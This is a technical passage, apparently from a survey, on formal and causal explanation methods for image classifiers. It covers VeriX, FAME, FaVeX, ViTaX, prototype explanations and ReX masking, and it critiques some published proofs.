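∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ∉ S) → κ(x) = c

A distance-restricted AXp is a minimal set of this kind. If S is empty, the condition means that no combination of changes of up to ε can alter the class, a property called local robustness. A changed image within this limit that gets a different class is an adversarial example. For any other S, the worst-case query is the same robustness check with the pixels in S held fixed.

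Many researchers already build tools that check robustness, and those tools can now compute explanations too. Marques-Silva concludes that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features.

Upward closure still holds, so the deletion algorithm works as before. A distance-restricted CXp is a minimal set of pixels in which changes of up to ε can alter the class, so each CXp has an adversarial example that changes only those pixels. The hitting-set duality between the two kinds of explanation also holds, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes.

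For example, the edge network from the previous section reports an edge if the pixels p and q differ by more than 0.5, and both are 0.5 in the instance. If ε is 0.3, freeing both pixels allows the values 0.2 and 0.8, which produce an edge. Freeing only one allows a difference of at most 0.3, so {p} and {q} are both distance-restricted AXps. If ε is 0.05, the pixels can differ by at most 0.1, so the class cannot change even with both free, and the only explanation is the empty set.

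### What the smaller guarantee leaves out

Recent experiments use small values of ε, such as 0.05 for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a free pixel can change by at most 12 levels in a digit and 2 in a traffic sign.

Suppose the left half of a cat photo is a distance-restricted explanation for "cat". Then slight noise in the right half can't change the class. But this guarantee only covers right halves that look almost exactly like the original, so it doesn't show that the network would still predict "cat" if the right half contained a dog.

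Explanations for different classes can also fit the same image. If a cat photo and a dog photo are both robust at the chosen ε, both have the empty set as their explanation, and every image matches the empty set. This is not a contradiction, because each guarantee covers only images within ε of its own photo.

An empty explanation means that no pixel changes within ε can alter this prediction. This shows that the network is robust around this input, but it doesn't identify any pixels as the reason for the class. Under the full guarantee, an empty explanation would mean that the classifier gives every input the same class. A larger ε might give a non-empty explanation, because a set of pixels that is sufficient for one ε is sufficient for every smaller ε, but not always for larger ones. When ε covers the whole brightness range, the condition is the same as the full guarantee.

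The restriction does prevent unrealistic images from making the explanation longer, because a photo that differs from a real one by two brightness levels per pixel still looks real.

### VeriX and VeriX+

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to networks under bounded pixel changes. It answers the algorithm's queries with Marabou, a verifier built by some of the researchers behind Reluplex. Marabou is exact, so given enough time it either proves that the class can't change or finds a counterexample.

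VeriX runs one query per pixel, and the order of the pixels strongly affects the size of the explanation and the running time. Starting with pixels that matter little helps, since the algorithm can probably free them. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. I think this objection concerns the length of the explanations more than their validity, since any order produces a correct, subset-minimal explanation.

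*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, an improved version of the method. It has better ways to order the pixels and tests them in blocks, using either binary search or QuickXplain. QuickXplain can find shorter explanations but takes longer.

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) found that the original VeriX's running time rose steeply as they resized MNIST digits from 10 by 10 up to 50 by 50 pixels. Going from one to four hidden layers of 50 units increased the running time only moderately. VeriX+ makes fewer queries, but each one still requires an exact verifier, and Marabou can't use the graphics processors (GPUs) that make other verifiers fast.

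### Testing a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make each query easier by running it on a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly into a single unit. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the original network too.

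Their toy example has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes, and the network predicts class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the hidden units have the ranges 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. The score for class 1 is twice the first unit plus the other two, so it lies between 15 and 22. Merging all three units gives a single unit with the range 3 to 7 and a total weight of 4, which widens the score's range to between 12 and 28. (The actual method also tracks the errors that merging can introduce.) The table shows both scores for two tests:

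| Inputs fixed | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | all three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| 3 | all three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | unclear |
| 3 | first two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

When only input 3 is fixed, the ranges of the fully merged network overlap, so the test can't determine whether input 3 is sufficient by itself. Splitting off one unit narrows the ranges enough to prove that it is.

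The full algorithm tests each pixel as follows:

1. Merge units to get a small network, and test whether the pixel can be free.
2. If the test succeeds, free the pixel.
3. If it fails, take the apparent counterexample and run the original network on it. If the class really changes, keep the pixel fixed.
4. If the class doesn't change, the counterexample came from the merging. Split some of the merged units and test the pixel again.

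In the worst case, the algorithm tests the original network, so given enough time it returns the same subset-minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm. But most pixels don't need the full network, and the average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos. On GTSRB, it fell from about six and a half hours to less than three.

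The savings matter even more under a time limit, because the explanation has to keep every pixel the algorithm hasn't tested yet. With a limit of 100 seconds on MNIST, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. The best fixed network size, 50% of the units, gave an average of 286. Networks with 10% of the units were too imprecise and gave an average of 507, while networks with 90% were too slow and gave an average of 373.

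Bassan and colleagues also tested whether Anchor's explanations were sufficient. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. These failures are harder to dismiss than those on tabular data because the counterexample has to lie within the allowed distance of the image. On tabular data, a single strange input anywhere in feature space could refute a rule.

### FAME: replacing the network with linear bounds

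FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, encloses the network's output between linear bounds, then frees pixels whose combined effect on the bounds is too small to change the class. It uses exact queries only in an optional last stage.

To see where the bounds come from, take the edge network with ε = 0.3, and suppose that only one of the two pixels can move. Then p − q lies between −0.3 and 0.3. On this range, the output of h₁ = ReLU(p − q) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The same is true of h₂ = ReLU(q − p), so

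h₁ ≤ (p − q + 0.3)/2

h₂ ≤ (q − p + 0.3)/2

When we add these bounds, p and q cancel, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so no edge can appear. Adding each unit's maximum output would give 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is too high to prove this. The linear bounds give a tighter limit because they include how each unit depends on the pixels.

FAME applies this idea to a whole network in four steps.

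1. **Bounds:** For each rival class, FAME computes a linear formula that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted class. As long as the formula's value isn't above zero, the rival can't overtake.
2. **Contributions:** The value of the formula at the original image shows how much room is left before the bound reaches zero. This is the budget for that rival. FAME then calculates how much of each budget every pixel could use up by changing within ε.
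3. **Batches:** It frees a whole batch of pixels if their contributions stay within every budget.
4. **Tightening:** It recomputes the bounds for a smaller set of possible images and looks for more pixels to free.

The second and third steps treat the bounds as a multiclass linear classifier and the contributions as its losses. Freeing pixels in batches is safe because the sum includes the effect of every pixel in the batch, which separate tests of each pixel do not.

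An example from the paper has three pixels and two rival classes, with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

Finding the largest possible batch is NP-hard with several rivals, so FAME greedily picks the pixel whose largest share is smallest. It frees pixel 3 first and then pixel 1, which together use 5 and 11 of the two rivals' budgets. Adding pixel 2 would bring the total for rival 1 to 12, which exceeds the budget, so pixel 2 stays fixed. In the experiments, choosing batches with an exact solver shortened explanations by fewer than nine features on average, but each round took 9 to 12 times as long.

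The tightening step is essential because the bounds get looser as more pixels are allowed to change. If both pixels of the edge network can change by 0.3, their difference can reach 0.6, and the linear bound on h₁ + h₂ also rises to 0.6. That bound is above 0.5 even at the original image, where the true sum is 0, so the budget is negative and FAME can't free either pixel.

FAME therefore first assumes that at most m pixels differ from the original image, and frees a batch of at most m pixels under that assumption. The bounds remain valid for this batch because changing only its pixels alters at most m pixels. FAME tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch. In the next round, all the pixels already freed can change, along with a limited number of others.

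In the edge example, m = 1 gives the bound of 0.3, so FAME can free p. The next round must let both pixels move, which raises the bound to 0.6, so q stays fixed. The result is {q}, a correct distance-restricted AXp.

Finally, FAME uses the linear bounds to test each remaining pixel separately. The explanation is always sufficient, because a rival class's true lead can't exceed its bound. Using this linear approximation makes FAME faster, but the explanation may not be minimal, since the bounds can be too loose to show that a pixel is safe to free.

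Users who want that proof can add a second phase. It first runs fast adversarial attacks to search for counterexamples, each of which proves that a particular pixel must stay fixed. The attacks can run in parallel, because a counterexample for one pixel remains valid however many other pixels are freed. VeriX+ then checks the pixels that the attacks didn't settle.

### How FAME compares with VeriX+

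Boumazouza and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with ε = 0.05 and two GTSRB networks with ε = 0.01. FC stands for a fully connected network and CNN for a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each entry gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
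| MNIST-FC | 280.16 in 13.87 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 224.41 in 13.72 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 in 56.72 s | 122.09 in 5.60 s | 113.53 in 33.75 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 in 56.18 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 332.66 in 9.26 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 in 185.03 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 138.12 s |

On GTSRB-CNN, FAME alone was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and produced shorter explanations. FAME's explanations can be shorter even though only VeriX+ guarantees subset-minimality, because a subset-minimal explanation isn't always the smallest possible. FAME's approximate bounds left few features for the exact second phase to remove, fewer than nine per explanation on average for each network and none on GTSRB-CNN.

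Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but on GTSRB-FC its explanations were larger, with or without the second phase. I also find it puzzling that explanations for this network averaged 243.18 features after one round of batching but 332.74 after all rounds, since further rounds are meant to free more pixels. I therefore put more weight on the improvement in speed, which appears on all four networks, than on the comparison of sizes.

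The averages also leave out any of the 100 images tested for each dataset that were already robust and so had an empty explanation.

The networks were small. GTSRB-CNN, for example, has two small convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 ReLU units. It distinguishes only the ten most common types of traffic sign, with about 90% accuracy.

### Larger networks

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies CIFAR-10 photos. Its developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, and the experiment set ε to the same value. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, but FAME finished for every image it processed.

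A single round freed an average of 5.53 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated tightening raised the average to 476.38 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful GPU. The average explanation then contained about 53% of the pixels.

However, the paper reports only 240.84 freed pixels for the full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels separately. Those tests should only increase the number of freed pixels, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. If 240.84 is correct, the average explanation contained about 76% of the image. With either figure, the average explanation probably wouldn't tell a person much about why the network chose that class.

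De Palma and colleagues work with much larger networks, on which an exact verifier often runs out of time. The usual response is to keep the pixel in question fixed, but the explanation then mixes pixels that matter with pixels that the verifier couldn't settle. Their alternative sorts all pixels into three groups:

- **Invariants** are pixels that the verifier has proved safe to free.
- **Counterfactuals** are pixels for which it has found a change of class.
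- **Unknowns** are pixels for which it ran out of time.

The last two groups form the explanation. The algorithm lets the unknown pixels vary while it tests others, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In an example with nine features, the standard method frees features 1 to 5 and 8, and returns {6, 7, 9}. It finds a counterexample only for feature 6 and runs out of time on 7 and 9. The new method marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary. It then also finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so its explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with feature 7 less certain than the others.

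This explanation is longer, but it separates the features with a known counterexample from the one without. A counterfactual still isn't always necessary, because its counterexample may depend on an unknown. Feature 8 is a counterfactual here, but the standard method could free it while keeping feature 7 fixed.

De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, also reuses work from earlier queries. The verifier answers a query by splitting it into cases according to which ReLU units are on, and FaVeX carries these splits over to the next query. They report that FaVeX finds counterfactuals even for networks with hundreds of thousands of units. On their MNIST network, which has about 230,000 ReLU units, the counterfactuals covered only a small part of one digit and suggested how it could turn into another.

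The large networks in the FaVeX experiments came from certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Developers rarely train ordinary image classifiers this way, so these results don't show that FaVeX could explain a standard ResNet50.

### A guarantee against one dangerous mistake

Another way to save computation is to rule out only the worst mistake. ViTaX, the tool presented in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user choose the class to rule out. The paper gives the example of a stop sign, which is far more dangerous to mistake for a 60 km/h limit than for a no-passing sign.

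ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the predicted class and the dangerous one. It then uses binary search to find how many pixels from the top of the ranking can change by ε without the dangerous class scoring as high as the predicted one. With 16 pixels, it might find that changing the first eight is unsafe, the first four safe, the first six unsafe and the first five safe, and so report the first five. A 784-pixel image takes about ten queries.

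ViTaX reports pixels that can safely change, which is almost the reverse of an AXp's list of pixels that have to stay fixed. The guarantee covers only the chosen class, so changing the reported pixels could still make the network classify the stop sign as a no-passing sign.

### Regions instead of fixed pixels

Labbaf and colleagues keep the full guarantee but no longer require an explanation to fix pixels at exact values. A space explanation is a formula that describes a region of input space in which every input receives the same class. For the edge network, this formula covers every image without an edge:

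p − q ≤ 0.5 ∧ q − p ≤ 0.5

The AXp {p} covers only images in which p is exactly 0.5. The formula covers far more images because it describes a relationship between the two pixels.

To find such formulas, Labbaf and colleagues use a technique from logic called Craig interpolation. They give a solver two statements that contradict each other:

1. The input is this particular image.
2. The network assigns the input another class.

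The solver uses its proof that the first two statements contradict each other to derive a third. This third statement follows from the first, contradicts the second and involves only the pixels, so every image that satisfies it must receive the original class. The method needs only one query, which is easy because the first statement fixes every pixel.

For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 units, ten times as many as in the largest networks of the 2019 experiments, this took about ten seconds per image. The guarantee again covers images at any distance from the instance, but the guaranteed region can be tiny. One of the five interpolation algorithms tested returned only the original image. Three others produced formulas with an average of 209 inequalities, and the fifth produced formulas with more than 67,000. Attempts to simplify these formulas exceeded the two-hour limit for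 the dataset.

Larger images hardly slowed the method, but deeper networks slowed it more than they slowed VeriX. Labbaf and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work.

### Prototypes instead of pixels

An explanation of a network's decision can also refer to visible traits. ProtoPNet, a well-known design, compares parts of an image with prototypes, characteristic details learned from training images. It scores each prototype by its similarity to the best-matching part of the image, and a linear layer turns these scores into a class. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) compute formal explanations from the prototype scores in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*.

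In their example, a network has to decide between an emperor penguin and a royal penguin:

| Prototype | Score for this image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. ProtoPNet explains a decision by listing the prototypes with the highest scores. If it lists only one, the explanation is the royal beak. But another image could have the same score for the royal beak, 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the emperor neck patch. The emperor's total would then be 137, so the network would predict an emperor penguin, but the explanation would still be the royal beak.

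To get a guarantee, Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of their scores until no other class can win. Every prototype outside the list can score at most as much as the lowest one on it. With only the royal beak listed, the emperor prototypes could each score up to 8, which is enough to change the prediction. If the emperor neck patch joins the list with its score of 3, no other prototype can score above 3. Royal's lead is then at least

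80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14

The first term comes from the royal beak, the second from the neck patch, and the last two from the emperor beak and the belly at their highest possible scores. The royal crest adds nothing in the worst case. The two listed scores are therefore sufficient, even though one of them counts against the prediction.

This calculation doesn't need a solver, because the last layer is linear. It also doesn't require analysing the part of the network that turns pixels into scores, so that part can be large. Soria and colleagues used standard image networks, including ResNets, on datasets of birds, cars, pets and flowers.

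A second version of the method also uses the distances between prototypes. If part of an image is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the emperor beak prototype, then the distance from the image part to the emperor beak prototype must be between 4 and 6. One listed comparison can therefore limit the part's distances to many other prototypes.

The explanations were still long. On every dataset except MNIST, the ten highest scores were usually too few to guarantee the class. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the first version needed an average of 239 prototypes. The second version needed 671 comparisons between image parts and prototypes when the prediction was correct, and all 98,000 when it was wrong. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

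These explanations cover every image that produces the listed scores, however different its pixels are. But they don't show which pixels produce those scores, or whether a detail the network matches to "royal beak" would look like a beak to a person.

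## Explanations found by masking pixels

The methods for image networks described so far need access to the network's weights. Users in healthcare often lack that access because many networks there are proprietary. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for users without access. It hides parts of an image, runs the network on the rest, and looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the class. This takes seconds on a full-size network like ResNet50. But each result establishes the class of only one masked image, while an abductive explanation guarantees the class of every image that shares the listed pixels.

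### Pixels that are either shown or masked

The method gives each pixel two possible states. A shown pixel has its original value, and a masked pixel has a fixed masking value, such as black. Write v_S for the image that shows only the pixels in S. Then S is an explanation for class c if

κ(v_S) = c, and κ(v_R) ≠ c for every smaller set R inside S

Testing the first condition takes only one run of the network. If the network assigns class c to the fully masked image, the only explanation is the empty set.

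The definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which defines what it means for one particular event to cause another. Chockler and colleagues prove that if the fully masked image doesn't receive class c, then S is an explanation exactly when masking S is an actual cause of the image not receiving c. The proof assumes that pixels are causally independent, so masking one doesn't alter another. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that an object placed in front of a scene leaves the uncovered pixels unchanged.

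### How ReX chooses the pixels

ReX, the tool that implements this approach, first ranks the pixels and then reveals them in order:

1. ReX splits the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of them, with the other rectangles masked.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the number of rectangles in the smallest explanation that includes it. A rectangle that appears in no explanation gets 0.
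3. It splits the rectangles with high responsibility into four again and repeats the test. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting splits and averages the results for each pixel.
5. It starts again from the fully masked image and reveals pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest. As soon as the original class returns, it stops and reports the revealed pixels.

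*You Only Explain Once* (2023) illustrates the second step with two cases. A part that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, and each part in a smallest sufficient set of five has a responsibility of 1/5. The pseudo-code in Chockler and colleagues' paper uses a different count, but their definition and worked example use this one. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, ReX keeps one fully shown while it splits the other.

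ReX keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of pixels by assuming that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail in principle, especially for adversarial images, but report that they don't encounter such failures in practice.

One of their examples is a photo of a bus with a person in front of its middle. The rear tyre alone is enough for ResNet50 to return "bus". The front tyre isn't quite enough, so the explanation that contains it also includes a small piece of the rear one.

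### Restoring the confidence as well as the class

A small set of pixels can restore the class with very little confidence. Kelly and Chockler therefore add two requirements. Their algorithm goes through ReX's ranking with two copies of the image, one fully masked and one fully shown. It reveals each pixel in the first copy and masks the same pixel in the second. It stops when both of these conditions hold:

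- The first copy receives the original class, with at least a fraction δ of the original confidence.
- The second copy receives a different class.

They call the result a δ-complete explanation. A second algorithm then adds pixels from the bottom of the ranking until the confidence matches that of the original image, to four decimal places in the experiments. These are the adjustment pixels. For a photo of a washbasin, ResNet50 gives these results:

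| Pixels shown | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| whole image | washbasin | 0.6 |
| sufficient set | washbasin | 0.04 |
| δ-complete set | washbasin | 0.757 |
| everything except the δ-complete set | toilet seat | not given |
| δ-complete set and adjustment pixels | washbasin | 0.6 |

A confidence of 0.04 can be the highest score because the network chooses among 1,000 classes. The last row of the table covers 82% of the image because many adjustment pixels were needed to lower the confidence from 0.757 to its original value.

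Masking the δ-complete set of pixels can show which details separate two similar classes. In a photo of a colobus monkey, this set lies around the muzzle, and masking it changes the class to guenon, another monkey.

### Results on full-size networks

Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t on the photo datasets ImageNet, PascalVOC and ECSSD. On a powerful GPU, computing all the types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 seconds for Swin_t. ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels shown to restore the class and the fewest masked to change it. MobileNet needed the most pixels to restore the class.

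Chockler and colleagues measured the average share of the image in ReX's sufficient sets, using ResNet50 and two other networks:

| Network | ImageNet | PascalVOC | ECSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| ConvNext-Large | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 22.1% | 20.1% |

They also revealed pixels in the order ranked by other tools until the model gave the original class again. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, this took 4.9% of the image with Grad-CAM (which uses the network's internal layers), 6.5% with LIME and 66.9% with a version of SHAP. ReX's ranking gave smaller sets than the others under the same test.

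The abductive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed in 2019 contained about 64% of the pixels, even though their networks were tiny. Explanations found by masking involve different networks and images, but also a different test. A masked background contains no dog or page of text that could favour another class, so a little evidence for "cat" can be enough for the network to choose that class.

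### The ladybug that becomes a newt

ResNet50 classifies one of Kelly and Chockler's photos, shown in full, as a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. ReX finds a small set of pixels that is sufficient for this class when all other pixels are masked. But when Kelly and Chockler reveal a few more pixels, the class changes to "eft", a young newt.

The network therefore lacks mask stability, the property that revealing more of a partly masked image never changes its class. Kelly and Chockler call this property monotonicity too. It is related to monotonicity in brightness if the mask is black. Suppose a classifier is monotonic in brightness and returns "ladybug" both for the image that shows only S and for the whole image. Any image that shows S and some other pixels lies between those two in brightness, so the classifier must return "ladybug" for it too. With a black mask, a case like the newt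 would therefore prove that the network isn't monotonic in brightness either.

Upward closure still holds for abductive explanations of the same network, because their guarantee already covers the images with more pixels revealed.

To see what goes wrong without mask stability, imagine a simplified photo with three parts: the ladybug's spots, its antennae and a leaf. The network never returns "ladybug" if the spots are masked. If they are shown, it returns the following classes:

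| Other parts shown | Class |
|---|---|
| none | ladybug |
| leaf | newt |
| antennae | newt |
| leaf and antennae | ladybug |

The spots alone are sufficient, and {spots} is the only explanation. But an algorithm that starts with all three parts and tries masking them one at a time will keep all three, because masking any one changes the class. The result is only locally minimal, as can happen with probabilistic explanations.

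ReX adds parts instead of removing them. It finds the right answer immediately if it ranks the spots first, but if it ranks them last, it also returns all three parts. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) therefore describes ReX's output as approximately minimal.

Testing whether a set of pixels is sufficient takes only one run of the classifier, but no known efficient algorithm can always check whether the set is minimal. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. A simplified version of their proof starts with a Boolean formula that is false when all its variables are 1. Each variable corresponds to one pixel and is 1 when that pixel is shown. The classifier returns class c if the formula is true or if every pixel is shown. The set of all pixels is then an explanation exactly when the formula has no solution,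 because any solution would describe a smaller set that also produces class c.

### When masking gives an abductive explanation

Kelly and Chockler say they prove that a causal explanation in their setting is equivalent to an abductive explanation. But their proof is about a stronger kind of explanation than the one ReX computes.

The stronger kind follows *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024), which defines an explanation relative to a set of contexts. Each context is a way of filling in the pixels outside the explanation, and the explanation must produce the class in every context. Kelly and Chockler allow any image to serve as the mask. If the contexts include every possible image, the explanation must preserve the class whatever values the other pixels take, which is the definition of an abductive explanation.

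The algorithm, however, uses one masking value and tests only the images that its ranking produces. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 2,000 pixels in the explanation, the possible guarantees differ enormously in scope:

| Content of the other 48,176 pixels | Images covered |
|---|---|
| the masking value everywhere | 1 |
| the original or the masking value at each pixel | 2^48,176 |
| any colour at each pixel | 2^1,156,224 |

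ReX checks that the set it returns meets the condition in the first row, but an abductive explanation must meet the condition in the last. If mask stability held, the first condition would imply the second, but the ladybug example shows that we can't assume mask stability for ResNet50. Even mask stability wouldn't imply the last condition, because it concerns only images made from the original photo and the mask.

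Chockler and Halpern had suggested that the outputs of existing tools fit the second row. Their example is a cat photo with several explanations, such as the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws. They write that such explanations match the definition for the original image and all its partial coverings. The ladybug is a counterexample, since the partial covering classified as a newt still shows the whole sufficient set.

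Kelly and Chockler therefore combine two different kinds of explanation when they state that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones and are also efficient to compute. The sets with those properties are the ones that hold in all contexts, which are not the sets that ReX finds in seconds. Running the network can't establish that a set found by ReX holds in all contexts, because an auditor with only black-box access would have to evaluate every completion.

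### Errors in the supporting proofs

Several of the formal results in Kelly and Chockler's paper are wrong or incomplete as printed. The simplified ladybug photo is enough to test most of them. The experiments don't depend on these results.

**The inclusion in Lemma 4.2 is backwards.** The lemma compares explanations that hold in several contexts, including the fully masked image, with explanations that need to hold only for the fully masked image. It states that every explanation of the first kind is contained in one of the second kind, when in fact every explanation of the first kind contains one of the second. This is because an explanation generally needs more pixels to hold in more contexts. In the ladybug photo, {spots} is enough if everything else is masked, but the only set that preserves the class however the other parts are masked is {spots, leaf, antennae}.

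**A lemma on overlap needs another assumption.** Kelly and Chockler define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels that changes the class when only those pixels are masked. In the example, masking any one part of the whole photo changes the class, so {spots}, {leaf} and {antennae} are necessary explanations. The lemma states that every explanation that holds in multiple contexts shares a pixel with every necessary explanation. The proof works if the contexts include all partial maskings. If the fully masked image is the only context, {spots} qualifies as an explanation of the first kind but shares no pixel with {leaf}.

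**Lemma 4.7 is stated for the wrong image.** According to the lemma, contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient explanations for the fully masked image "in the same setting". If each part can only be shown or masked, the contrastive explanations of the whole photo are {spots}, {leaf} and {antennae}, the same as the necessary ones. The only sufficient explanation is {spots}, so the two kinds aren't equivalent. The lemma holds if the instance is the fully masked image, because revealing the spots is then a minimal change that switches the classification to "ladybug".

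The earlier version of the paper, *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), used "contrastive" for the pixels whose masking changes the class, which is closer to the standard definition.

**Theorem 4.9 understates the difficulty of the strongest explanations.** It states that deciding whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete for several kinds of explanation, including those that hold in multiple contexts. In the proof, the certificate that a set isn't minimal is a smaller set that also works, and the proof assumes that an algorithm can check this certificate in polynomial time. Checking it requires testing the smaller set in every context. This is feasible for a short list of contexts, but an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ partial maskings, too many to test one by one in polynomial time.

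If the contexts include all possible images, the problem is to decide whether a set is an abductive explanation, which is Dᵖ-complete for classifiers in general. It is therefore in co-NP only if NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem's proof of co-NP-completeness works for necessary explanations, which involve only one image per set.

### The case for masking

Chockler and colleagues considered but rejected a guarantee that covers all values of the other pixels. They argue that such a guarantee leads to much less intuitive explanations of images, and cite Anchor's results on images as evidence. The 2019 explanations of the digit 1, which didn't follow its shape, support their argument.

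Masking is also practical where formal methods aren't. It works for any network that returns a class, including one that a hospital can use but not inspect. ReX also ran on standard versions of ResNet50, ConvNext and ViT, without the certified training used for the largest networks in the FaVeX experiments. A small set of pixels that restores the class can be useful evidence of whether a network relies on the animal or on the background, even without a guarantee about other images. In one test, Chockler and colleagues placed black patches over parts of ImageNet photos without changing the class. For ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches.

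But masking pixels creates a similar problem with impossible inputs. A photo in which 96% of the pixels have the same value is as unlike a normal photo as many of the completions that make abductive explanations long. The explanation may therefore depend on how the network happens to respond to large blank areas.

It is also hard to use masking to explain why a network found nothing. If the network already classifies a blank brain scan as "no tumour", the explanation for that class is the empty set. Chockler and Halpern add that a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels. They suggest using medical knowledge instead. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size could rule out a tumour without showing the whole scan.

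Kelly and Chockler's more general masks allow a user to test an explanation further without access to the network's internals. The user could paste the ladybug pixels onto 300 photos drawn at random from a large collection, instead of onto a blank background. If the network returned "ladybug" every time, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of the photos in the collection would change the class when used as a background. The user would have to choose the pixels before drawing the photos, since pixels chosen because they worked on those 300 backgrounds could do much worse on others.
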